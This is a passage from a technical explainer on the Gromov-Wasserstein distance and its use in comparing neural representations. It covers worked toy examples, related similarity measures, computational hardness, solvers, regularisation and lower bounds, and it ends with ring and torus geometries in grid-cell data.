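# Gromov-Wasserstein distance for comparing the geometry of neural representations, and its sensitivity to sample size

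## Comparing two clouds of activity that share no axes

The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance measures how differently two sets of points are arranged. Computing it requires only the distances between points in the same set. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use it to compare representations. A representation is the activity of a set of biological or artificial neurons in response to a set of inputs. Researchers might ask whether two mice arrange the same images alike, or whether a trained network arranges them as a brain does.

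In *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that counted well over 30 other methods for such comparisons. The best-known ones require that both systems responded to the same inputs and that the researcher knows which response belongs to which input. The GW distance does not require this, but it is harder to compute, and its value changes with the number of points in the sample.

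### One table, two clouds

A recording can be reduced to a table with a row for each unit and a column for each stimulus. The small example below shows responses in arbitrary units.

| | Stimulus a | Stimulus b | Stimulus c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Read by columns, the table gives a cloud of stimuli. Each neuron supplies an axis, which is how Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region's representation. Stimulus a sits at (0, 0), b at (3, 0) and c at (0, 4), and the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. This is the decoding manifold: anyone who knows where the population's activity lies in the cloud can decode which stimulus the animal saw. ("Manifold" properly means a smooth curve or surface. In practice there is a finite set of points, a point cloud, which may or may not lie near one.)

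The same six numbers, read by rows, give a cloud of neurons. Neuron 1 sits at (0, 3, 0) and neuron 2 at (0, 0, 4), a distance of 5 apart. Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024), in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*, called this kind of cloud the encoding manifold, though they build theirs through several processing steps rather than from raw rows. They first tested the method on a simulated circuit in which each neuron prefers one orientation of a striped pattern, and gave the algorithm only the neurons' responses, with no information about the wiring. Neurons with neighbouring preferences respond alike, so they land near each other, and the cloud forms a ring.

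The two clouds also make "sample size" ambiguous. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) proposes the GW distance as a tool for interpretability and analyses the responses of 1,139 mouse retinal neurons to six stimuli, each moving in eight directions. The sample size here could be any of the following.

- **The number of points.** The decoding cloud has 48 and the encoding cloud has 1,139.
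- **The number of measurements behind each distance.** A distance between two stimuli draws on 1,139 neurons, while a distance between two neurons draws on their responses to 48 conditions.
- **The number of repeated trials.** Each entry in the table is an average over presentations of the same stimulus, about 15 of them in the drifting-grating recordings that the same study took from the Allen Institute for Brain Science.

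Adding stimuli to an experiment does not make up for having too few trials. Suppose two stimuli evoke exactly the same true response in $N$ neurons, each neuron adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every trial, and the experimenter averages $T$ trials. The true distance between the two responses is zero, but the expected squared distance between the measured points is $2N\sigma^2/T$, which shrinks only as trials are added, however many other stimuli the experiment includes. For such cases, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend cross-validated distance estimates, which scatter around zero instead. They also show that a simple bootstrap (resampling the data with replacement) over both subjects and stimuli counts the measurement noise three times.

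### Why coordinates do not carry over

Suppose a second laboratory records the same two neurons with the same three stimuli but lists the neurons in the opposite order. Stimulus b is now at (0, 3) and c at (4, 0). The square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables is about 7.1, although nothing about the animal has changed. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) notes that the order of neurons is arbitrary, yet reordering them almost always produces a non-zero difference.

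Distances between stimuli are better suited to this comparison. The first five rows of the table below follow the catalogue of transformations in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025).

| Difference between the two systems | Coordinates of each stimulus | Distances between stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Units listed in another order | Entries trade places | Same |
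| Axes rotated or reflected | Any entry may change | Same |
| A constant added to each unit's activity | Entries shift | Same |
| All activity multiplied by one factor | Entries grow by that factor | Grow by that factor |
| Axes stretched unequally or sheared | Any entry may change | Generally change |
| Different number of units | Lists of unequal length, so no subtraction is possible | Still one number per pair of stimuli, though the values may differ |

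Researchers comparing two representations have to choose whether to treat them as the same if they differ only by a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for doing so, partly because rotating the inputs does not affect the course of gradient-descent training in linear networks. They argue against ignoring stretching as well, because a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many units as examples, and some layers of real networks are that wide. Klabunde and colleagues argue that rotation can matter, because some word embeddings have an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright", and rotating the axes would destroy that interpretation.

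Rotation also affects the two clouds differently. Rotating the neural axes of the toy recording by 45 degrees leaves the triangle of stimuli with sides of 3, 4 and 5, but it moves the neurons to about (0, 2.1, −2.8) and (0, 2.1, 2.8) and increases the distance between them from 5 to 5.7. So two populations with identical decoding clouds can have different encoding clouds. Bertram and colleagues base their case for studying the neuron cloud on this kind of difference.

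### Three measures that need paired stimuli

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to test computational models against brain recordings without first deciding which model unit corresponds to which recording channel. For each system, the researcher estimates the activity pattern for each stimulus and computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, then correlates the two resulting tables. Many studies use a rank correlation, which depends only on the ordering of the dissimilarities. RSA doesn't require matched units, but it does require matched stimuli, because the correlation compares the entry for each pair of stimuli in one table with the entry for the same pair in the other. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states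 that RSA "assumes a fixed mapping between objects".

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, replaces dissimilarities with similarities. In the linear version, the researcher subtracts each unit's average over the stimuli and then takes the dot product of the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli $i$ and $j$. With $K_{ij}$ for the dot products in one system and $L_{ij}$ for those in the other,

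$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the indices $i$ and $j$ refer to the same stimuli in both systems. It is closely related to RSA, and Williams notes in his essay that the two become formally equivalent once RSA includes a similar centring step.

CKA also shows why the number of recorded neurons matters. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the standard estimator, which corrects for having few stimuli, is still too low when the recording covers few neurons. If both recordings have $Q$ neurons and both representations have effective dimensionality $\gamma$ (roughly, the number of directions in which activity varies appreciably), the estimate averages about $1/(1 + (\gamma - 1)/Q)$ times the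 true value. In one of their simulations, the two populations are perfectly aligned, so the true CKA is 1, but with 200 neurons and a dimensionality of 300 the formula gives 0.40. Adding more stimuli would not remove this bias. Their own estimator, which also corrects for the sampling of neurons, recovers a value close to 1.

Procrustes analysis compares the points directly. The researcher centres both clouds, scales them to the same overall size, rotates or reflects one until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining squared distance. Bertram and colleagues report one minus this distance as Procrustes $R^2$, so 1 means a perfect fit. If the systems have different numbers of units, the researcher first reduces both to a common number of dimensions or pads the smaller one with zeros. Williams and colleagues favour this family because its distances obey the triangle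 inequality (two systems close to a third cannot be far from each other), which the usual forms of RSA and CKA do not guarantee. Procrustes analysis also requires paired stimuli, because it aligns each stimulus's point in one cloud with the point for the same stimulus in the other.

We can see the effect of a wrong pairing by comparing the toy recording with a copy of itself, first with the correct labels and then with the labels shifted by one, so that a is paired with b, b with c and c with a.

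| Measure | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.65 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 1 | 0.75 |

Three stimuli are far too few for a real analysis, and the exact numbers mean little, but the stimuli form the same triangle in both columns.

### When nobody can supply the pairs

Often there are no correct labels to use, as when two experiments use different stimuli. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) built encoding manifolds from recordings that the Allen Institute made with still and drifting gratings. They compared the manifold for primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, with the one from their earlier work, which had used different stimuli, recording equipment and laboratories. They judged the two similar because both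 looked continuous. That may well be right, but they made the comparison by eye, and RSA could not have quantified the similarity.

Comparing different animals is difficult even when the stimuli match. Dyballa and colleagues (2024) showed matched stimuli to retina and visual cortex, so a researcher could pair the stimuli and run RSA on the decoding clouds. But the encoding clouds contain 1,149 retinal cells and 640 cortical neurons, with no known correspondence between individual cells and no reason to think one exists.

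Matching neurons is not much easier in artificial networks, although every unit can be inspected. Kornblith and colleagues describe earlier attempts to match neurons between separately trained networks, one of which found only very small matching subsets in the intermediate layers. When the points being compared are neurons, they usually lack counterparts.

A researcher who knows the pairs may also withhold them to test whether geometry alone can recover them. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* does this with people's judgments of objects and image-recognition networks' representations of the same objects.

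### From moving weight to comparing distances

If the pairs are not known, the method has to find them. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies such matchings, and its traditional example is moving earth. Suppose soil lies at kilometres 0, 1 and 2 along a road, in heaps of ½, ¼ and ¼ of a unit, and the goal is to have heaps of ¼, ¼ and ½ at the same places. One plan looks like this:

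| | To km 0 | To km 1 | To km 2 | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From km 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| From km 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| From km 2 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| **Total received** | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

A table like this is a coupling. Each row adds up to the weight available at a point in the first set, and each column adds up to the weight required at a point in the second. A coupling can split a point's weight, as this one does at kilometre 0, so the two sets need not contain equal numbers of points. A coupling's score is the sum of each amount times the square of the distance it travels, which here is ¼ × 1² + ¼ × 1² = ½. Carrying ¼ from kilometre 0 to kilometre 2 would give ¼ × 2² = 1. No coupling scores lower than ½, so the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between the two arrangements is the square root of ½, about 0.71.

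Ordinary optimal transport requires a distance from each point in the first cloud to each point in the second. No such distance exists between a cloud with two neural axes and a cloud with three. Even when the clouds have the same number of axes, the result can be misleading. For example, we can give each stimulus in the toy recording a weight of ⅓ and transport the cloud onto a copy with the neurons listed in the other order. The optimal coupling matches b, at (3, 0), with c, at (4, 0), and c, at (0, 4), with b, at (0, 3). It matches two of the three stimuli wrongly and gives a distance of about 0.8 between two copies of the same data.

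Like the Wasserstein distance, the GW distance uses a coupling, but it has a different cost. Suppose a coupling matches point $i$ in the first cloud to point $k$ in the second, and $j$ to $l$. We can't measure the distance from $i$ to $k$, but we know the distances from $i$ to $j$ and from $k$ to $l$. If the matching respects the geometry, those two distances should be close. The GW distance is the smallest average mismatch between such paired distances that any coupling can achieve.

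For the toy recording with its neurons swapped, matching each stimulus to itself pairs the distances 3, 4 and 5 with equal distances in the other copy. The mismatch is zero, and the minimisation finds this matching without any labels for neurons or stimuli. Doubling all the activity in one copy would pair 3 with 6, 4 with 8 and 5 with 10, so the GW distance would no longer be zero, whereas the RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores would stay at 1. If the triangle were equilateral, all six ways of matching its corners would give zero mismatch, so the correct one could not be identified from the GW distance.

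## How the distance is defined and computed

The GW distance compares two metric-measure spaces. Each consists of a set of points, a distance between every pair of points, and a weight on each point, with the weights adding up to 1. For a cloud of $n$ stimuli or neurons, each point usually gets a weight of $1/n$.

Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the first space and $a_i$ the weight of point $i$. Let $D'_{kl}$ and $b_k$ be the same quantities in the second. In a coupling $P$, the entry $P_{ik}$ is the weight that point $i$ shares with point $k$, so row $i$ adds up to $a_i$ and column $k$ to $b_k$. The GW distance of order 2 is then

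$$\mathrm{GW} = \left( \min_{P} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left(D_{ij} - D'_{kl}\right)^2 P_{ik}\, P_{jl} \right)^{1/2}.$$

The product $P_{ik}P_{jl}$ is the probability of drawing the match $i$–$k$ from the coupling and then, independently, the match $j$–$l$. The sum is therefore the average squared mismatch over random pairs of matches, and the square root converts its minimum back into units of distance. When a coupling splits point $i$ between $k$ and $l$, the sum includes a term with $i = j$ but $k \neq l$. This term compares a distance of zero with $D'_{kl}$, so splitting a point always contributes a positive term.

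*Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for comparing shapes, credits the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to Facundo Mémoli's work of 2007 and 2011, which built on Mikhail Gromov's work of 1999. Karl-Theodor Sturm proposed a related distance in 2006, defined as the smallest ordinary Wasserstein distance that can be achieved by placing both spaces inside a common one. Mémoli's version needs no common space. It is also a softer version of the older Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which has no weights and depends only on the single worst mismatch, so one stray point can determine the result.

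### When the distance is zero

The GW distance is zero exactly when there is a weight-preserving isometry between the two spaces. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves this for a broad class of spaces. For finite clouds, if the average mismatch is zero, then $D_{ij} = D'_{kl}$ whenever the coupling matches $i$ to $k$ and $j$ to $l$. If the coupling splits point $i$ between $k$ and $l$, setting $j = i$ gives $D'_{kl} = D_{ii} = 0$, so $k$ and $l$ are the same point. The coupling therefore splits no point, and by the same reasoning it merges no two points, so it is a one-to-one matching that preserves every distance and weight.

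So the GW distance ignores translations, rotations and reflections, as well as the labels of the points. Because it ignores the labels, it can be zero even when two animals group the stimuli differently. Suppose one animal's responses to cats and dogs are close together and its responses to cars are far from both, while a second animal's responses to cats and cars are close together and its responses to dogs are far from both. If the triangles formed by each animal's three responses have the same side lengths, the GW distance between the decoding manifolds is zero.

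Peyré also proves that the GW distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two spaces is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. A very simple third space is therefore useful for bounding the distance between the other two.

### The distance to a single point

Let the second space be a single point with weight 1. Only one coupling exists, as Arya, Auddy and colleagues (2023) note in *The Gromov-Wasserstein Distance Between Spheres*, because all the weight has to go to that point. Every $D'_{kl}$ is zero, and no minimisation remains:

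$$\mathrm{GW}(X, \text{point}) = \left( \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\, a_i a_j \right)^{1/2}.$$

This is the root-mean-square distance between two points drawn at random from $X$, counting the zero distance when both draws give the same point. For the toy recording with sides 3, 4 and 5, it is $\sqrt{100/9} \approx 3.3$.

Bertram and colleagues use this quantity to normalise the GW distance between the encoding manifold of a subpopulation of neurons and that of the full population. They scale the distance by the GW distance from the full manifold to a copy collapsed onto its centroid, with a jitter of $10^{-8}$ to avoid numerical problems. Apart from the jitter, the collapsed copy is a single point, so the result is the GW distance relative to the overall size of the full cloud. They label this baseline a maximum, but the GW distance can exceed it. Suppose 98% of the neurons sit at one place and 2%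 at another, one unit away. The root-mean-square distance is about 0.20. A subpopulation with one neuron from each place has a root-mean-square distance of 0.71, so by the triangle inequality its GW distance to the full cloud is at least 0.51, over two and a half times the baseline.

When all activity grows by a factor $c$, matching each point to its enlarged copy gives a mismatch of $|c-1|$ times the root-mean-square distance. The triangle inequality through the single point shows that no coupling gives a smaller mismatch. Doubling the toy recording therefore puts it at a GW distance of exactly 3.3 from the original. Researchers who want to compare shape but not size have to rescale both clouds first.

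The GW distance also depends on the density of points. For example, two recordings might each contain two tight clusters of neurons one unit apart, with the neurons split evenly between the clusters in one recording and three-quarters to one-quarter in the other. The clusters are in the same positions, but the squared GW distance is 3/8, giving a distance of about 0.61. If both recordings were split evenly, moving the clusters in one of them from 1 unit apart to nearly 1.9 would produce the same distance. An electrode that picks up one cell type more readily than another could create such a difference in density between recordings of two identical populations.

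The number of points does not in itself affect the GW distance. Replacing a point with two copies at the same location, each with half the weight, leaves the distance unchanged. Díaz Martín, Medri and Murphy (2025) use a general form of this fact in *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* to turn spaces of different sizes into equivalent ones of equal size. Sample size still affects the result because a different sample has its points in different places.

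### A triangle and a line

Most GW distances require a computer, but the distance between the following two point clouds can be calculated by hand. The first cloud consists of the three corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The second consists of points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Every point has weight 1/3.

Expanding the square in the definition gives three sums. Two of them don't depend on the coupling, because the rows and columns of $P$ have fixed totals:

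$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2 a_i a_j + \sum_{k,l} D_{kl}'^2 b_k b_l - 2 \max_P \sum_{i,j,k,l} D_{ij} D'_{kl} P_{ik} P_{jl}.$$

The first sum has six ordered pairs of corners at distance 1, each with weight 1/9, so it equals 2/3. In the second sum, the squared distances on the line are 1, 1 and 4, and each counts twice with weight 1/9, so it equals 12/9 = 4/3. The two sums add up to 2.

That leaves the cross term. In the triangle, $D_{ij}$ is 1 if $i \neq j$ and 0 if $i = j$, so the cross term is the sum of $D'_{kl}P_{ik}P_{jl}$ over everything, minus the part with $i = j$:

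$$\sum_{k,l} D'_{kl}\, b_k b_l \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{k,l} D'_{kl}\, P_{ik} P_{il}.$$

The first part is the average distance on the line, $2(1+1+2)/9 = 8/9$. The second part can't be negative, and it is zero only if no corner of the triangle shares its weight between two different points on the line. The maximum of the cross term is therefore 8/9, and

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = 2 - 2 \cdot \tfrac{8}{9} = \tfrac{2}{9}, \qquad \mathrm{GW} \approx 0.47.$$

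Under each of the six one-to-one matchings, two of the three sides agree and the third pairs a distance of 1 with a distance of 2. That mismatch of 1 occurs in two of the nine ordered pairs of points.

### Several numbers for the same two clouds

Published definitions of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance differ in whether they include a factor of 1/2 and whether they take a root. Mémoli put the factor of 1/2 in front, and Arya and colleagues keep it, as do Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026) in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*. Peyré and Díaz Martín and colleagues leave it out. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, report the minimum itself without taking a root.

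Other variants change what the distance compares. Many papers use differences between squared distances, $D_{ij}^2 - D_{kl}'^2$, because squaring Euclidean distances simplifies the algebra. Arya and colleagues define a family of distances with two parameters, $p$ and $q$. They raise the original distances to the power $q$, take the absolute difference, raise it to the power $p/q$, average, take the $p$-th root and halve the result. Setting $p = 4$ and $q = 2$ let them calculate the exact distance between spheres of any two dimensions.

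The table applies five of these conventions to the triangle and the line. In the last column, both clouds are twice as large.

| Convention | Triangle and line | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, square root, no factor | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Distances, square root, factor 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Distances, no root, no factor | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Squared distances, square root, no factor | 1.41 | 5.66 |
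| Squared distances, fourth root, factor 1/2 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

The first three rows are easy to convert between, but no formula converts them into the last two, because squaring the distances changes which differences matter most. For example, under the first convention, a cloud of two equally weighted points 2 units apart is closer to a pair 3 units apart (0.71) than to a pair 0.9 units apart (0.78). With squared distances, the values are 3.54 and 2.26, so the order reverses. Houry and colleagues object to squared distances because long distances dominate the result and make it sensitive to outliers.

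Papers also differ in how they measure distance within a cloud and in whether they rescale the clouds beforehand. So if one paper reports a GW value of 0.3 and another reports 0.5, the first pair of representations may not be more alike than the second.

### Why the exact value is hard to find

In general, no short argument covers all couplings at once, as one did in the triangle example. The objective contains products of entries of $P$, so it is a quadratic function of the coupling. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) shows that the GW problem is also non-convex whatever the data. An algorithm that keeps going downhill will reach the minimum of a convex function, but a non-convex function can have many local minima of different depths, and the algorithm can stop at one that isn't the lowest.

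For Euclidean distances, Peyré shows that the objective is concave over the set of couplings, so at least one minimum lies at a corner of that set. If both clouds have the same number of equally weighted points, the corners are the one-to-one matchings. At least one best coupling is therefore one-to-one, which makes it easier to interpret. This doesn't make the search much easier, because 20 points already allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ matchings.

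Papers had long described the problem as NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. The 2024 note pointed out that nobody seemed to have proved this. Breitung and colleagues proved it in October 2026 for every order $p \geq 1$, even for two graphs of equal size with equal weights on their vertices. They start from a puzzle known to be hard, which asks whether $3m$ whole numbers can be sorted into $m$ triples with equal sums. One graph contains a path for each number, with that many vertices. The other contains a cycle for each triple, with as many vertices as the required sum. If the puzzle has a solution, three paths fit around each cycle and only the ends of the paths cause distortion. If it has none, any coupling must break up a path, and the distance is strictly larger. An algorithm that computed GW distances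 quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gave a simpler proof of NP-hardness for order 2 a few weeks later. In the proof, one space encodes a ring of $n$ points and the other an arbitrary network, and the best coupling reveals whether the network contains a closed route through every vertex. Both spaces consist of points in Euclidean space, and the comparison uses squared distances. Being Euclidean therefore does not by itself make the distance easy to compute for clouds of activity vectors, although the construction needs more dimensions as the number of points grows.

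These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that the distance is hard to compute for typical neural data. Breitung and colleagues leave open whether approximating it is also hard.

### Linearise, solve, repeat

Practical solvers use the fact that the problem becomes ordinary optimal transport if one of the two copies of $P$ in the formula stays fixed.

1. Choose a starting coupling $P$. A common choice spreads every point's weight over the whole of the other cloud, so that $P_{ik} = a_i b_k$.
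2. For each possible match $i$–$k$, compute the average mismatch it would suffer if all other matches stayed as they are: $C_{ik} = \sum_{j,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 P_{jl}$.
3. Treat $C_{ik}$ as the cost of moving weight from $i$ to $k$ and solve the resulting transport problem.
4. Replace $P$ with the solution, or move part of the way towards it, and return to step 2 until the coupling stops changing.

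The expansion used in the triangle example reduces step 2 to two matrix multiplications. With $N$ points in each cloud, these take on the order of $N^3$ operations per round, or about 1.5 billion for the 1,139 retinal neurons of Bertram and colleagues. Computing the sums directly would involve about 1.7 trillion terms per round, because there are $N^2$ matches, each with a sum over $N^2$ terms.

When the procedure stops, the coupling is optimal for the costs computed from it. Every true minimum has this property, but so do other couplings. Suppose the procedure starts, for the triangle and the line, from the evenly spread coupling, in which every entry is 1/9. The cost of matching any corner of the triangle to either end of the line is then 1, and the cost of matching it to the middle is 4/9. Since every coupling sends a third of the weight to each point on the line, all couplings have the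 same total cost under these costs, 22/27, and the transport problem in step 3 can't improve on the starting one. A solver that keeps the starting coupling reports a distance of $\sqrt{22/27} \approx 0.90$ instead of 0.47. Because the objective is concave, this coupling is the worst of all couplings.

A solver that always returns a corner of the set of couplings would escape in one step, since every corner is a one-to-one matching and every one-to-one matching is optimal here. In larger problems, a solver can still end at a suboptimal matching. Houry and colleagues matched two poses of a human body from 500 random starting points and found 25 distinct local minima, most of which swapped body parts, such as left and right limbs. Of the 500 runs, 82% ended at one of the eight best minima. The correct alignment had the lowest value and was reached more often than any other minimum, but a single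 run could easily have ended elsewhere.

The sensible response is to run the solver from many starting points and keep the lowest value. A researcher can also choose the starting point deliberately. Houry and colleagues specified five pairs of landmarks on two body surfaces, at the top of the head and the ends of the limbs, to guide the solver to the intended match. Any coupling gives an average mismatch at least as large as the minimum, so an unregularised solver can overestimate the distance between two clouds but never underestimate it. Soh describes semidefinite relaxations, which often find the global minimum and prove that it is the global minimum, but require considerably more computation.

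### Entropic regularisation

Solving a transport problem exactly in every round is slow for large clouds. Many solvers therefore add a penalty that favours spread-out couplings and minimise

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 P_{ik}P_{jl} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,k} P_{ik} \log \frac{P_{ik}}{a_i b_k}.$$

The second sum is zero for the evenly spread coupling and grows as the coupling becomes more selective. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, step 3 can be solved quickly by Sinkhorn's algorithm, which starts by giving each match a weight of $a_i b_k \exp(-2C_{ik}/\varepsilon)$, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until both have the right totals. One pass takes about $N^2$ operations and runs well on graphics processors.

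With the penalty, a cloud is no longer at distance zero from itself. Suppose a cloud has two points, one unit apart and each with weight 1/2, and is compared with an identical copy. Without the penalty, each point goes to its own copy and the mismatch is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the best coupling sends about 2% of each point's weight to the wrong point. The average squared mismatch is then 0.042, which corresponds to a distance of 0.20, and the penalty adds 0.30 to the minimum of the objective. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the best coupling spreads the weight evenly and the distance is 0.71, so the cloud is as far from its own copy as it is from a single point, which has no structure at all.

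So readers need to know whether a paper reports the full minimum or only the mismatch part, and what $\varepsilon$ it used. They also need the scale of the data to interpret $\varepsilon$, because it has units of squared distance. If all activity doubles, $\varepsilon$ must quadruple to give the same degree of blurring. Houry and colleagues rescale their clouds to a radius of 1 and use $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

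A standard correction subtracts the self-distances. If $\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon$ is the regularised minimum, the corrected value is

$$\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon(X,Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon(X,X) + \mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon(Y,Y)\right).$$

Houry and colleagues prove that for a broad class of distances, including Euclidean ones, the corrected value is never negative and is zero for isometric clouds. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, it can also be zero for clouds with different shapes, so $\varepsilon$ still has to be kept small. Regularisation also doesn't remove the dependence on the starting point. In the triangle example, Sinkhorn's algorithm returns the evenly spread coupling for every $\varepsilon$, so a solver that starts there never leaves it in exact arithmetic.

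### Solving for a hundred thousand points

Memory is often the first obstacle to computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. A coupling between two clouds of 177,000 points each has about 31 billion entries, or 125 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and each of the two distance tables is just as large. The solver that Houry and colleagues presented in 2026 stores none of the three.

The solver relies on a 1938 theorem by Schoenberg. For many kinds of distance, including Euclidean distances and distances along a sphere, one can assign each point a list of features such that the squared distance between two lists equals the original distance between the points. Houry and colleagues show that the GW problem then splits into two simpler ones, and the solver alternates between them. The first is to find the best coupling for a fixed linear map from one cloud's features to the other's, which is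 an ordinary transport problem. The second is to find the best linear map for a fixed coupling, which has a direct formula. The solver stores only the features, the map and one number per point, and recalculates entries of the coupling as needed, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of points. Running time grows in proportion to the square of that number. A multiscale version runs the early rounds on coarse subsamples.

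They timed the solvers on pairs of three-dimensional shapes, using a laptop whose graphics card had 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Points in each cloud | Standard entropic solver | Earlier low-rank solver | New solver | New solver, multiscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 81 s | 15 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| 10,000 | 426 s | 45 s | 21 s | 5 s |
| 25,000 | Out of memory | 54 s | 21 s | 10 s |
| 100,000 | Out of memory | 2,444 s | 891 s | 196 s |
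| 177,000 | Out of memory | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 355 s |

Where several solvers finished, they reached similar minima, so the new solver's speed did not come from accepting much worse couplings. The exact feature lists can be very long, so the experiments approximated them with 20 features per point, which preserved 80% to 90% of the variance. That may be enough for the surface of a horse, but neural activity can vary in hundreds of directions, and would then need more features and more time. The new solver is also still a local method, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

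For many recordings, none of this is necessary. A table for 1,139 neurons has 1.3 million entries, which fits in a laptop's memory. The time saved is better spent trying more starting points.

### A lower bound from the distances alone

Since solvers err by overestimating the distance, a guaranteed lower bound would complete a range that contains the true value. Mémoli derived several such bounds, and the simplest to compute uses only the list of pairwise distances within each cloud.

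Every coupling $P$ of the points also matches distances with distances: it assigns weight $P_{ik}P_{jl}$ to the pairing of $D_{ij}$ with $D'_{kl}$. The row and column totals work out correctly, so this is a valid coupling between the two lists, in which $D_{ij}$ has weight $a_i a_j$ and $D'_{kl}$ has weight $b_k b_l$. But it is a coupling of a special kind, because it comes from a matching of points. If we allow all couplings between the lists, including those that no matching of points could produce, the minimum can only fall. The relaxed problem is ordinary optimal transport between numbers on a line, and its solution is to sort both lists and match them in order. If $U^{-1}(t)$ and $V^{-1}(t)$ are the distances below which a fraction $t$ of each list lies, then

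$$\mathrm{GW}^2 \;\geq\; \int_0^1 \left(U^{-1}(t) - V^{-1}(t)\right)^2 dt.$$

For $n$ points, sorting takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ operations and involves no starting point and no local minima.

Counting ordered pairs, the triangle has three distances of 0 and six of 1, while the line has three of 0, four of 1 and two of 2. When the two lists are sorted and matched, they differ by 1 in two of nine places, so the lower bound on the squared distance is 2/9. In this case the bound equals the squared distance, so a solver that returned 0.47, the square root of 2/9, would be provably correct. A result of 0.90 would be far enough above the bound to suggest that the solver might be stuck at a poor solution.

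The bound can also be zero for shapes that are not isometric, because it ignores which distances belong to the same point. Take a trapezium with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1), and a kite with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (1, −1). Both have the pairwise distances 2, 4, $\sqrt{2}$ twice and $\sqrt{10}$ twice, so the lower bound is zero. The shapes are not isometric because the two sides of length $\sqrt{2}$ meet at a corner in the kite but are opposite each other in the trapezium. With equal weights on the corners, the GW distance between them is $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{5}} \approx 0.87$.

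Peyré describes a stronger bound that keeps some of this information. Each point has a profile, the list of its distances to all points in its cloud. Computing the bound means comparing every profile in the first cloud with every profile in the second, then solving a single transport problem with the results as costs. For the trapezium and the kite, the bound is 0.62. The resulting coupling is also a reasonable starting point for the full solver, and it uses more information about the clouds than an even spread does.

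Arya and colleagues recommend such bounds for judging whether a solver has come close to the true minimum. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* replaces the GW distance with the simpler bound when comparing the shapes of proteins. In its experiments the bound distinguished well between different shapes, so pairs like the trapezium and the kite may be uncommon in practice. But a bound of zero shows only that two clouds have the same distribution of distances.

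## What the distance says about lines, rings, tori and spheres

Simple shapes make a good test of the GW distance because their geometry is known exactly and neural activity sometimes takes these forms. Each head-direction cell fires when an animal faces a particular direction. A full turn brings the animal back to its starting direction, so the joint activity of these cells traces a ring. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded hundreds of them at once and found that the joint activity of one module (a group of grid cells that work together) lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each data point is the module's activity at one moment, and its position on the torus corresponds to the animal's position in the room.

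Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, reanalysed part of these data to find out what kind of torus they form. They took about 150 cells and 15,000 moments from a rat in a square enclosure, and compared path lengths through the neural cloud with path lengths on three maps of the enclosure. The best fit was a rhombus in which a path that leaves through one edge re-enters through the opposite one. Joining the edges this way makes a torus with no thin tube, because both ways round are equally long, and this affects how far the torus is from a ring.

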